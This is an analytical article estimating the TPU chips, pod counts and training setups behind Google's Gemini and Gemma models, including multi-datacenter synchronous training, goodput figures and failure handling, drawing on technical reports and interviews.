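Scaling efficiency is the gain in training speed divided by the increase in the number of chips. The tests use four pods, or 1,024 chips, as the baseline. Going from four pods to 12 triples the number of chips, so at 99% efficiency training runs 2.97 times as fast. Going from four to 24 gives six times as many chips, so at 94% efficiency training runs 5.64 times as fast. This baseline makes the results look slightly better, because some of the efficiency lost by linking pods is already lost at four. Lohmeyer acknowledges that with a single pod as the baseline, efficiency at 24 pods is "over 90%".

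These results show that Google could pretrain a large model on Trillium by spreading it over many small pods connected by the slower data-center network. Lohmeyer also reports training Llama-3.1-405B more than 50% faster by moving some of the work to the host computers' memory. Trillium's limited memory is therefore a poor reason to think it couldn't have pretrained Gemini 2.0.

GPT-3 and both Llama models aren't an exact match for Gemini 2.0, however. They are dense, meaning that every parameter is used to process every token, while Gemini 2.0 is a mixture-of-experts model, which needs more coordination between chips. For mixture-of-experts models, Lohmeyer reports that Trillium is up to 3.8 times as fast as v5e but gives no scaling test across thousands of chips.

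The figure of 100,000, by contrast, is the number of Trillium chips that Google can connect to one Jupiter fabric, its name for a data-center network. Such a network can run many jobs at once, including customers' work and serving finished models. Lohmeyer adds that a single training job could grow to "hundreds of thousands of accelerators". Both numbers describe what the system can do, and he doesn't connect either to a Gemini run.

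The commenter on *Gemini 2.5 is the new SOTA* assumed that Google had trained Gemini 2.0 Pro in data centers with 100,000 Trillium chips, and therefore found the model disappointing next to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which OpenAI and xAI had probably trained with similar computing power. The commenter suggested that Google might have written it off as a failed run. A smaller training run would explain the disappointment just as well.

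At Trillium's peak of 918 teraFLOP/s per chip, 100,000 chips have a combined peak of 91.8 exaFLOP/s, equal to about 22 v5p pods. The 3,072 chips of the smallest test in the table reach 2.8 exaFLOP/s. Estimates for Gemini 2.0 based on these two chip counts would differ by a factor of more than thirty, and there is no evidence that Google used either number of chips to train it.

### At least 17,920 chips for Gemini 2.5

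Gemini 2.5's training hardware is better documented. The Gemini Team reported training it on "multiple" pods of 8,960 v5p chips each, which means at least 17,920 chips. At 459 teraFLOP/s per chip, their combined peak would be at least 8.2 exaFLOP/s.

The figure assumes that the run used whole pods, which is the natural way to read the sentence. But the team may have kept some chips as spares, as it did for Gemini 1.0, or used parts of each pod for other jobs. The largest v5p slice that Google rents to customers has 6,144 chips, and if the run had used only that many in each of two pods, the minimum would fall to 12,288. There is no maximum, because "multiple" pods could mean any number above one. The team's statement that the pods were in multiple data centers doesn't narrow the range, since two pods in two data centers would fit it.

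The minimum chip count applies only to the run the team describes, probably that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a smaller, distilled model that may have needed far fewer chips. The passage gives no separate figure for Flash or for Gemini 2.0, even if "this model family" includes Gemini 2.0.

The minimum also doesn't measure how much Google's training runs grew. The minimum for Gemini 2.5 has about 3.7 times the peak speed of the minimum for Gemini 1.5, but both assume two pods, so the whole increase comes from the switch from v4 to v5p. Google could have used eight v4 pods for Gemini 1.5 and two v5p pods for Gemini 2.5, and the newer run would then have had fewer chips and slightly less peak speed.

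## How was one training run spread over several data centers?

Google used data parallelism to train both Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Gemini 2.5 in more than one data center. Each pod had a complete copy of the model and a different share of the training data, and all the pods combined their results after every step. The Gemini Team has described in some detail how it dealt with hardware failures, but not how many data centers it used or where they were.

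Kurian gave DCD two reasons in 2023 for spreading out Ultra's training. A run on several sites can survive a power problem at one of them, and it can use more machines than a single site has the space and electricity for. The limited supply of electricity at each site has probably become the more important reason since then. Koley and Singh (2026) write in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that demand for AI computing often exceeds what one facility can supply, and that moving electricity is much harder than moving data through optical fiber.

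### One training step

At the start of a step, the system divides a batch of training data among the pods. Within each pod, Google also splits the model among the chips, because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. These chips have to exchange intermediate results many times per step, which they do over the pod's fast direct links.

Each pod runs its data through its copy of the model and computes a gradient. The gradient contains one number for each parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's errors. The pods get different gradients because they processed different data. They average the gradients over the network between pods, and each pod updates its copy with the average. For example, if two pods compute 0.2 and 0.4 for the same parameter, both use 0.3. All copies of the model are therefore identical when the next step begins.

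Training of this kind is synchronous, meaning that no pod moves on until every pod has contributed, so the slowest part limits the speed of the whole run. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that one chip running 10% slow makes the whole run 10% slower.

Google accepts this drawback partly because synchronous runs are repeatable. In the early 2010s, it often trained neural networks asynchronously on ordinary processors, and each copy of the model sent updates to a central server whenever they were ready. Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that the results of such training could depend on whether a web crawler was running on the same machine.

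Google coordinates these runs with software called Pathways. *Pathways* (Barham, Chowdhery and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as the first system designed to run one program efficiently across several TPU pods. Until then, programs written in JAX, Google's software for numerical computing, couldn't use more than one pod, because the operations that combine results across chips worked only over the direct links within a pod. Pathways can also use the data-center network, and one program controls all the chips. For Gemini 1.0, a single Python process directed the whole training run.

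To test Pathways, Barham and colleagues trained language models with 64 billion and 136 billion parameters on two groups of TPUs connected by the data-center network. Training was about 97% as fast as on a single group with as many TPUs as the two combined.

### How much data the sites exchange

Google hasn't published the size of Ultra or Gemini 2.5, so the numbers in this illustration are assumptions. Suppose a model has 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, each number in the gradient takes up 2 bytes, and two sites exchange gradients every 10 seconds. Each site first combines the gradients from its own pods, so it sends only one full set:

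- 10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits
- 1.6 × 10^13 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 × 10^12 bits per second

Each site has to send about 1.6 terabits per second and receive the same amount. This rate doesn't depend on the number of chips, so a site with ten pods sends no more than a site with one. For a mixture-of-experts model such as Gemini 2.5, the rate depends on the total number of parameters, even though each token uses only some of them.

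Either exchanging gradients every 5 seconds or using 4 bytes per number would double the requirement to 3.2 terabits per second. Using 4 bytes is realistic. Barham and colleagues report transfers of 1,030 gigabytes for the 136-billion-parameter model and 457 gigabytes for the smaller one, or between 7 and 8 bytes per parameter. That roughly fits 4 bytes in each direction, although they don't explain how they counted.

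Data centers can easily be connected at 1.6 terabits per second. That equals the data-center network bandwidth of 32 v5p chips, at 50 gigabits per second each. One pair of optical fibers between sites can carry about 25 terabits per second with standard equipment, according to Patel and colleagues, and large cloud companies often lay thousands of pairs between nearby data centers. The transfers shouldn't delay the computation much, because the Gemini Team used a compiler that schedules the two to overlap as far as possible.

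Distance also causes a delay, but Jeff Dean told Dwarkesh Patel that 50 milliseconds "doesn't matter that much" when a step takes at least a few seconds. SemiAnalysis, however, calculated that a signal takes 43.2 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, and thought this would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training. Dean's view is more convincing, since Google was already training across metropolitan areas. 50 milliseconds is also only 0.5% of a 10-second step, so even several round trips per step would add little time.

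### Keeping Ultra running

A bigger difficulty is that one failed chip can stop a synchronous run, and a run with more chips has more failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average time between failures by dividing the average for one chip by the number of chips. Its simulations assume that a chip fails once a year on average. At that rate, a run on 8,192 chips, the minimum for Ultra, would have a failure about every 64 minutes. A run on 17,920 chips, the minimum for Gemini 2.5 if it used whole pods, would have one about every 29 minutes. Google hasn't published the real failure rate of either chip.

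When hardware failed during Ultra's training, the optical switches could connect a spare cube in about 10 seconds. The Gemini Team kept redundant copies of the model's state in the machines' memory, so it could then recover from an intact one. Data parallelism makes this practical because the run needs several identical copies of the model anyway. The usual approach is to save checkpoints to storage periodically, then load the latest one after a failure and repeat the steps since. According to *Gemini*, this would have wasted too much time at Ultra's scale.

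As a result, goodput for the largest training job rose from 85% to 97%. The team defines goodput as the time spent computing useful new steps divided by the total elapsed time. The team doesn't say explicitly what the 85% refers to, but it is probably Google's earlier methods, since the team compares the speed of recovery with that of PaLM and PaLM 2. DCD mistakenly used the networking definition of goodput, which is the number of useful bits a network delivers per unit of time.

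Silent data corruption is harder to handle than a crash, because the faulty chip keeps running and spreads its wrong results to every copy of the model through the averaged gradient. The team made the whole system deterministic, so that repeating a calculation on healthy hardware gives exactly the same result. If a repeated step gives a different result, some hardware is faulty. The team also tested idle machines to find bad chips before they joined the run.

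### Gemini 2.5 and hourly failures

By the time of Gemini 2.5, hardware failures were interrupting training several times an hour. *Gemini 2.5* describes two improvements since Gemini 1.5. The team found them fairly simple to build because Pathways has a single controller with a view of the whole system.

The first was slice-granularity elasticity, which lets the run continue without the affected slice when part of the hardware fails. The system used to wait 10 minutes or more for healthy machines. Now it loses tens of seconds while it reorganizes, then runs at about 97% of normal speed, with somewhat less data per step, until the slice recovers.

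With three failures an hour, for example, waiting 10 minutes each time would waste half of the run, while waiting 30 seconds would waste 2.5%. The team's own figures are close to the 2.5%. Reorganizing took about 3.3% of the run's elapsed time, or two minutes an hour, which would fit three or four interruptions of 30 to 40 seconds.

If speed falls in proportion to the number of chips lost, the 97% figure also suggests that one slice was about 3% of the total, so there were roughly 33 slices. With 512-chip slices, the run would have used about 17,000 chips, or close to two pods. With 2,048-chip slices, a size that Jouppi and colleagues describe as popular at Google, it would have used about 68,000, or between seven and eight pods. The team doesn't give the slice size, so this estimate can't establish how many pods it used.

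The second improvement was faster detection of silent data corruption. On earlier large runs, finding the faulty machine could take many hours, and the team then had to redo the many steps that might have been affected. For Gemini 2.5, the system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums (short numerical summaries of the results) from each chip. It usually identified a faulty chip within minutes and removed it from the run.

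The system repeated about 0.25% of steps for this reason, and 6% of those repeats revealed real hardware corruption. That is 0.015% of all steps, or about one in 6,700. If we assume each step took 5 to 10 seconds, the team would have found a corrupted step every 9 to 19 hours on average.

That is far more often than the "every week or two" expected for Ultra, but the two figures measure different things. One faulty chip can corrupt several steps before the system removes it, and better detection finds errors that would have been missed before. The real rate for Gemini 2.5 could be higher, because the system repeated only steps that looked suspicious. Shazeer and Dean told Dwarkesh Patel that neural networks tolerate errors so well that a fault may only make the model slightly worse, without anyone noticing.

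Google has since moved some of this checking into the chip. Jouppi and colleagues write that Ironwood can test its own matrix units while in service. It also uses idle moments to repeat a random sample of its other calculations and compare the results. These comparisons have exposed defective chips that every other test missed.

### Was Gemini 2.5's goodput 93% or 89%?

The Gemini Team reports that 93.4% of the time in the Gemini 2.5 run "was spent performing TPU computations". About half of the rest went to reorganizing after failures, and half to rare cases in which elasticity didn't work. Around 4.5% of the computed steps produced no new progress because they were "replays or rollbacks for model debugging interventions".

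The Gemini 1.0 report counts only useful new steps towards goodput. By that definition, Gemini 2.5's goodput was 0.934 × (1 − 0.045) = 0.892, or about 89%, if all steps took about the same time. This slightly overestimates goodput, because it treats the periods with a missing slice as fully productive.

Jouppi and colleagues nevertheless give Gemini 2.5's goodput as 93% and call the 97% for Gemini 1.0 "a similar measure". They define goodput as the rate of effective training progress, and their example subtracts only the time a system spends recovering from errors. The 93% fits that example, but it isn't comparable with the 97%. On the Gemini 1.0 definition, the wasted share rose from 3% to about 11%, not to 7% as their figures suggest.

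Google did not necessarily become worse at handling failures. The Gemini 2.5 run was probably larger, and most of the repeated steps came from people investigating the model's behavior rather than from broken chips. It is unclear whether the team subtracted such steps when it calculated the 97% for Ultra, although the definition of that figure implies that it did.

Goodput also differs from utilization, the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's arithmetic. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), a paper on Google's TPUs, presents a broader measure that combines chip availability, the efficiency of the software that manages the job, and how well the program uses the hardware. The Gemini figures leave out the last of these, so a run could have 97% goodput and still use less than half of its chips' peak speed.

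### The limits of working in lockstep

Elasticity becomes less effective as runs grow, because every failure still briefly stops all the chips. Douillard and colleagues at Google simulated this, assuming one failure per chip per year. They compared synchronous training with their own method, Decoupled DiLoCo, in which groups of chips train separately without waiting for each other.

| Simulated chips | Synchronous, without elasticity | Synchronous, with elasticity | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight groups |
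|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

The percentages use another definition of goodput that also counts missing slices as a loss. They depend heavily on the assumed failure rate, so the comparison between methods is more informative than any single number.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group takes its own training steps and sends a different piece of its model to a central program at each step. The central program combines whatever versions have arrived, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result. A failure stops only one group, and the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. At 2 bytes per parameter, sending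 one full gradient over such a connection would take 38 to 96 seconds, which is far too slow to do at every step.

Asynchronous training runs are harder to repeat exactly, but Douillard and colleagues solve this by recording the order of events so they can replay it. Dean had suggested much the same idea to Shazeer in the 2025 interview.

The method would also make it easier to train one model on several generations of TPU. Douillard and colleagues tested this on a small model, but their paper is inconsistent about which chips they used. The main text lists v5e and v5p, while the results caption lists v6e (Trillium) and v5p. They trained only experimental models of up to 9 billion parameters, so their results aren't evidence of how Google trained any released Gemini model. Gemini 2.5's training was synchronous, according to its technical report.

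### What "multiple data centers" leaves open

Google hasn't given the number of data centers for any Gemini model. The distance between them is also uncertain, because "multiple data centers" can mean neighboring buildings on one campus or facilities in different states. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dean said that Google's largest training runs used "many, many pods in multiple metro areas" and were fully synchronous. He thought that the Gemini 1.5 technical report had mentioned multiple metro areas too. His account is good evidence that Google had trained across metropolitan areas by early 2025, but he didn't name the areas or say how far apart they were. He gave 50 milliseconds as an example of a tolerable delay, not as a measurement.

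Jouppi and colleagues write in their conclusion that Google can train across "multiple regions" with more than 90% goodput. They cite the Gemini 2.5 report for this, but it mentions only multiple data centers. As Google engineers, they may know that the run covered more than one region, or they may have paraphrased the report loosely.

Google also hasn't disclosed how it divided the work between sites. Patel and colleagues explain that a site with three quarters as many chips as another can process about three quarters as much data per step, and the system can weight its gradient accordingly. One large site could therefore have done most of the training, and a much smaller one the rest.

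### Where the sites might be

Outside analysts have tried to identify Google's main TPU locations. They infer where Google could have trained Gemini, but their work doesn't show where Google trained any particular model.

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues identified two main regions where Google has several large sites close together. One is on the border of Iowa and Nebraska, where Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion are about 15 miles apart and Lincoln is about 50 miles away. They estimated that Council Bluffs and Papillion together had more than 500 megawatts of capacity in 2023, and that TPUs used a large portion of it. The other is around Columbus, Ohio, where they reported that the New Albany site already had TPU v4, v5 and v6, without specifying which v5.

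These locations fit what Google has disclosed. Light in a fiber travels 50 miles and back in less than a millisecond, so distance would barely slow a synchronous run. Patel and colleagues also claim that Google used software called MegaScaler to train across campuses within a region. The claim has some basis, because the Gemini 1.0 report mentions a "MegaScale" part of the compiler that schedules communication between chips. However, the report doesn't connect MegaScale to any location.

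The Ohio site's mix of chips is weaker evidence that Google trained Gemini there than it seems. The mix covers the generations that Google used for Gemini up to 2.5, but Google also uses TPUs to run finished models and rents them to customers. *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, a more recent description by measuredai, puts Google's Ohio cluster at four campuses in three counties, which shows how large the cluster has become but doesn't show what Google trained there.

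Technical limits don't rule out many sites either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a company could spread one large pretraining run over dozens of sites thousands of kilometers apart. Nearby sites are still the better guess for the early Gemini models, because short connections are cheaper and easier to build. But Google could have combined data centers in Iowa and Ohio, or used others that the analysts didn't consider.

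## Which chips, and how many, trained the Gemma models?

Google is much more specific about Gemma than about Gemini. The technical report for each of the four main generations gives the type and exact number of chips used to pretrain each model. Google trained both Gemma 1 models on v5e. For Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, it used v5e for the small models, v4 for the middle size and v5p for the largest. For Gemma 4, released in 2026, it used Trillium for every size except one.

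The figures below come from *Gemma*, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025), *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026). Each model's name includes its approximate size in billions of parameters (B). E2B and E4B are named for their "effective" sizes, which leave out some large lookup tables. 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. The pod column shows the minimum number of pods needed, calculated by dividing the number of chips by the size of a pod and rounding up.

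| Model | Chip | Number of chips | Pods, at least | Training tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 2B | v5e | 512 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | v5e | 4,096 | 16 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | v5e | 512 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | v4 | 4,096 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | v5p | 6,144 | 1 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 1B | v5e | 512 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | v5e | 2,048 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | v4 | 6,144 | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma 3 27B | v5p | 6,144 | 1 | 14 |
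| VaultGemma 1B | Trillium | 2,048 | 8 | about 53 (calculated) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Trillium | 4,096 | 16 | not given |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Trillium | 6,144 | 24 | not given |
| Gemma 4 12B | v4 | 12,288 | 3 | not given |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Trillium | 6,144 | 24 | not given |
| Gemma 4 31B | Trillium | 10,240 | 40 | not given |

Gemma 2 27B, from 2024, is the earliest Gemini or Gemma model that Google has publicly credited to v5p.

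### Fitting the chips into pods

Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 3 27B each used 6,144 chips, but the 12B model trained on TPU v4 and the 27B model on TPU v5p. That many chips fill one and a half v4 pods, so the 12B run must have exchanged gradients over the data-center network. They fill only 96 of the 140 cubes in a v5p pod, or 69%, so the 27B run could have stayed entirely on the fast direct links between chips.

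Both 27B models used 6,144 chips, which is also the most that Google Cloud will schedule for a customer's v5p job. The Gemma Team may have been working under the same limit as customers, or may have found the largest standard slice convenient. Google Cloud's largest slice is 16 by 16 by 24 chips, while the team arranged the chips for Gemma 2 27B as 8 by 24 by 32, though both shapes contain 96 cubes.

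There is a similar coincidence on v4, where the two 12B models used 6,144 and 12,288 chips. These are two and four times 3,072, which was once the most v4 chips a customer could use in a single slice. Google could have trained Gemma 4 12B on four slices of that size in four different pods instead of filling three pods. Gemma 2 9B's 4,096 chips would fill a v4 pod, leaving none of the spare cubes that the Gemini Team kept for Gemini Ultra, so that run may also have used parts of two pods.

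On v5e and Trillium, even the smallest runs needed several pods, because a pod has only 256 chips. The team trained Gemma 1 7B on 4,096 chips in 16 pods, with 16 copies of the model in each pod and each copy split among 16 chips. The 2B model was small enough for every chip to have its own copy.

### Gemma 3's sharding table

Sharding means dividing a job among chips. The team described Gemma 2's sharding by the number of copies of the model and the number of chips that shared each copy. The 27B model had 768 copies on 8 chips each, which makes 6,144 chips. For Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the team gave three numbers, labeled data, sequence and replica. Multiplying them should give the number of chips.

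| Model | Data | Sequence | Replica | Product | Chips reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 16 | 2 | 512 | 512 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 16 | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16 | 16 | 24 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 8 | 32 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 16 | 8 | 32 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16 | 16 | 24 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 16 | 16 | 48 | 12,288 | 12,288 |
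| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 16 | 16 | 24 | 6,144 | 6,144 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 16 | 40 | 10,240 | 10,240 |

Every product matches. The team doesn't explain the three labels, but their meanings are fairly standard. A replica is a group of chips that together hold one complete copy of the model. Within a replica, "data" is the number of groups that receive different training examples, and "sequence" is the number of pieces each example is cut into so that several chips can work on the same text. For Gemma 3 27B, 24 × 8 gives 192 chips per replica, and 32 replicas make 6,144.

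The team pretrained Gemma 3 mostly on sequences of about 32,000 tokens. If sharding works as described, each chip in the 27B run handled about 4,000 tokens of a sequence, and each chip in the smaller runs handled about 2,000. Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 had a context length of about 8,000 tokens. Longer sequences produce more intermediate results for the chips to store, which is probably why the team began splitting sequences across chips.

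The replica column also indicates how the work was spread over pods. For both Gemma 3 models trained on v5e, a replica has 16 × 16 = 256 chips, exactly one pod. The same is true of three of the four Gemma 4 models trained on Trillium, while the fourth, E2B, has two replicas per pod. Google used the same approach for Gemini.

### VaultGemma and the missing factor of four

Google first named Trillium as the training chip of a Gemma model in the 2025 report on VaultGemma, a research model with 1 billion parameters trained with differential privacy. This method adds noise during training to limit how much any one example can influence the finished model.

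The VaultGemma Team reports a "2 × 16 × 16 configuration of TPUv6e totaling 2048 chips", but 2 × 16 × 16 is only 512. The batch size shows that 2,048 is right. Each core processed four examples at a time, and the team added up gradients from 64 rounds before each update. A TPUv6e chip has one core, so 2,048 chips would process 2,048 × 4 × 64 = 524,288 examples per update. The expected batch size was 517,989, about 1.2% less. The team pads its batches to a fixed size and puts the padding at under 2%, which is consistent with that gap. With 512 chips, the batch would have been 131,072.

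The correct shape is therefore probably 8 × 16 × 16, or eight pods. The mistake may have come from *Gemma 2*, which has an almost identical sentence about its 2B model, with the same 2 × 16 × 16 shape and a correct total of 512 v5e chips.

VaultGemma's token count doesn't appear in its report either, but the training settings are enough to work it out:

- 517,989 sequences × 1,024 tokens = about 530 million tokens per update
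- 530 million tokens × 100,000 updates = about 53 trillion tokens

The team used the 13-trillion-token dataset from Gemma 2 27B and went through it about four times. The 1-billion-parameter model therefore processed nearly four times as many tokens as Gemma 3 27B. That is unusual for such a small model, but private training works well only with very large batches. The team shortened the training sequences to make batches of that size practical.

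### Gemma 4: chip counts without token counts

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026 and published the technical report three months later, according to Kili Technology, a company that sells data-labeling tools. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, describes the architecture, data and test results but not the training hardware, so someone who read only the card might think Google had stopped disclosing which chips trained Gemma.

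The Gemma 4 technical report has the same kind of hardware table as the earlier reports, but it doesn't give the number of training tokens. The Gemma Team had published token counts for every size of Gemma 1, 2 and 3. Kili Technology noticed the omission and found that a revised version of 24 July didn't fix it. Google hasn't explained the change.

Outsiders can most easily estimate how much computing a training run took from the number of tokens, together with the number of parameters. They have both for Gemma 3 27B, which was trained on 14 trillion tokens. For Gemma 4 31B, they know the number of parameters and the number of chips (10,240), but not the number of tokens or the length of the run.

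The hardware table still confirms that Google has pretrained language models on thousands of Trillium chips. That doesn't show how Google trained Gemini 2.0, which came out more than a year earlier and may have been far larger, but it weakens the argument that Trillium was mainly for inference. Google Cloud's *Trillium (v6e) introduction* also lists training first among the uses for which the company optimized the system.

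The Trillium runs also used a lot of computing power for the size of the models. The 4,096 chips that trained E2B, the smallest Gemma 4 model, have a combined peak speed of about 3.8 exaFLOP/s, compared with about 2.8 exaFLOP/s for the 6,144 v5p chips that trained Gemma 3 27B. Google may have trained E2B on far more data than earlier small models, or it may just have finished the run sooner.

The team trained the larger Gemma 4 models with slice-granularity elasticity, which Google had also used for Gemini 2.5. The team reports that an interruption now delays training by a few seconds instead of many minutes. If each slice was one pod, losing one of the 40 pods in the 31B run would have left 97.5% of the chips working.

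The team trained every Gemma 4 model on Trillium except the 12B, which used 12,288 v4 chips. That is the most chips used for any Gemma model, and v4 is the oldest chip in the table. Together, those chips have a peak speed of about 3.4 exaFLOP/s, compared with 9.4 for the 31B run, so the number of chips alone is a poor guide to the size of a run.

The 12B model also shows that Google was still pretraining on v4 in 2025 or later. Google trained it from scratch on data that extends to January 2025, so the run can't have ended before then. Gemma 3 12B is weaker evidence, because Google released it early in 2025 and could have finished pretraining it the year before.

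### Gemma 3n and other variants

Gemma 3n is a 2025 model for phones and other devices with little memory. A copy of its preview card, *Access Gemma on Hugging Face*, lists the training hardware as "TPUv4p, TPUv5p and TPUv5e". "TPUv4p" is presumably the ordinary v4, not v4 lite, which is an inference chip. The hardware line has no chip counts and doesn't match chips to models.

Google seems never to have published a full technical report on Gemma 3n. In the Gemma 4 report, the Gemma Team cites a web page for Gemma 3n but papers for Gemma 1, 2 and 3. Gemma 3n is therefore the main gap in an otherwise continuous record of chip counts.

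The list of three chips is also harder to interpret than Gemma 3's, where each chip trained particular model sizes. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3n model card*, the smaller E2B model is nested inside E4B, so one main training run probably produced both. Google may have used different chips for different stages, or for different parts of the system, such as the audio and image encoders. It may also have reused the list from Gemma 3, which was trained on the same three generations.

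Some other variants start from a finished Gemma model. The *PaliGemma 2* models (2024), for example, add image understanding to Gemma 2. The hardware used for this additional training isn't evidence of which chips pretrained the underlying language model.

### Why did Google choose these chips?

Google doesn't explain why it chose a particular chip for any Gemma model. The Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports come closest with the sentence "Each model configuration is optimized to minimize training step time." This probably refers to how the work was divided among chips that had already been chosen. If the team had simply chosen the fastest chips, it would have trained Gemma 3 12B on v5p, as it did the 27B, rather than on v4.

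Price could explain the use of v5e for small models. At Google's late-2023 list prices, a petaFLOP/s of peak speed cost about $6.10 an hour on v5e, $9.20 on v5p and $11.70 on v4. But v5e and v5p offer nearly the same performance per dollar by Google's own performance figures. Google Cloud reported that v5e delivered 2.3 times the performance per dollar of v4. It also reported that v5p trains large language models 2.8 times as fast as v4, and v5p cost 1.3 times as much, so its performance per dollar was about 2.1 times that of v4. These two figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different tests, and the v5p test used a model with 175 billion parameters.

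Price is a bad explanation for the choice of v4, which was the worst value of the three by either measure. But list prices aren't Google's costs. Google had already paid for its v4 chips, so using them for another training run cost it only electricity, upkeep and the value of other work the chips could have done.

Memory probably influenced the team's decision to split Gemma 2 27B among groups of 8 v5p chips. Each group has 760 gigabytes of memory. Matching that would take 48 v5e chips, and splitting a model among more chips requires more communication. The model would also have fit on v5e chips, though. Its 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. Training requires several times more memory than that, but still much less than the 4,096 gigabytes in a v5e pod.

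Small pods wouldn't have been a serious obstacle to training the 27B models either. According to Google Cloud, a v5e pod's data-center connection carries 6.4 terabits per second. At that rate, a pod could send a full set of gradients for a 27B model, at two bytes per number, in less than a tenth of a second.

Google trained the 31B Gemma 4 model, the largest Gemma so far, on a chip with a third of v5p's memory and pods one thirty-fifth the size. This is the best evidence that neither memory nor pod size determined Google's choice of v5p for the largest models in 2024. v5p may have been the most convenient chip, but it wasn't the only one that would have worked.

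The remaining explanation is availability, which fits the whole record best. The Gemma Team used new chips soon after they appeared, but not always the newest. Gemma 3 used no Trillium chips, although Google had said about three months earlier that it trained Gemini 2.0 on them. If Trillium was scarce then, Google would naturally have given Gemini priority. The number of v4 chips per run also grew, from 4,096 for Gemma 2 to 6,144 for Gemma 3 and 12,288 for Gemma 4, which would make sense if Gemini's move to newer hardware freed up v4 chips. This explanation remains a guess, because Google doesn't publish how many chips of each generation it has or how it uses them.

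### What the Gemma reports leave out

None of the five technical reports gives the length of a training run or the chips' utilization. The VaultGemma report comes closest, giving the number of updates and the batch size but not the time per update. Outsiders can estimate the training time of the models with reported token counts if they assume a plausible utilization.

The Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 reports estimate carbon emissions from pretraining, an indirect measure of energy use, at about 131 and 1,248 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, respectively. The team based these figures on hourly energy readings from its data centers but published neither the readings nor the emissions per unit of electricity, so the totals can't be converted precisely into chip-hours. Each total also combines all the models of a generation. The infrastructure sections for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 have no emissions estimate.

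The chip counts cover only pretraining. Google's later training of Gemma 3 included distillation from a large instruction-tuned model and reinforcement learning with rewards for correct mathematics and working code. The team doesn't name the hardware used for this later training.

A larger omission is the teacher, the model whose outputs a distilled model learns to imitate. Google distilled Gemma 2 2B and 9B but trained the 27B without a teacher. The team doesn't name the teacher, but it was probably the 27B, because a passage on its experiments refers to "our target distillation from 27B to 9B". If so, some of the 9B model's ability came from a run on 6,144 v5p chips as well as from its own run on v4.

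Google distilled all four sizes of Gemma 3 from a teacher model, but did not disclose the teacher's size or the chips that trained it. A Gemini model is an obvious candidate, since Google designed the two lines together and Gemma 3 uses Gemini 2.0's tokenizer. The teacher also had to process the training data, up to 14 trillion tokens for the 27B model, to supply 256 sampled probabilities per token. It is unclear whether any of the 6,144 chips did this additional work.

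The Gemma 4 report doesn't mention a teacher model, but the team says it followed "a similar pre-training as Gemma 3", so it probably used distillation again. If so, the 10,240 Trillium chips account for only part of the computing behind the 31B model. The chip count also doesn't show how long the chips ran, which could have been two weeks or three months.

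## What has Google said about the chips behind Gemini 3 and later models?

Google has said that it trained Gemini 3 on TPUs, but has not said which generation. The model cards for the main Pro and Flash models that followed, up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, are no more specific, and most only refer readers to an older card. No public statement appears to link Ironwood or the eighth-generation TPUs to the training of a particular Gemini model. Google named the chip that trained Gemini 2.5 in a technical report, but it seems not to have published a similar report since.

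### The standard passage

The hardware entry in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) states that "Gemini 3 Pro was trained using Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs)," but doesn't give the chip generation, number of chips, number of sites or training time. The rest of the entry describes TPUs in general, stating that they train language models much faster than ordinary processors, often have a lot of memory and can be combined into pods.

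The passage is boilerplate, so its details aren't evidence about any one model. Google used the same words in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, the card for an earlier and smaller model, and in the *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, for a model that generates video with sound. The mention of "large amounts of high-bandwidth memory" is therefore no reason to favor v5p or Ironwood over Trillium, which has much less memory per chip. The remark that training "can be distributed across multiple TPU devices" describes what TPUs can do, not what Google did for this model.

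The software entry is slightly more informative because it describes what Google did: "Training was done using JAX and ML Pathways." But it doesn't help with a chip count, since Pathways can manage a run on one pod or several, and the same line appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* and on the card for Gemini 3 Flash.

Google did expand the Gemini 3 Pro card in other ways. In the introduction, it says the card has more information than earlier ones and mentions the training dataset, distribution and intended uses, but not hardware.

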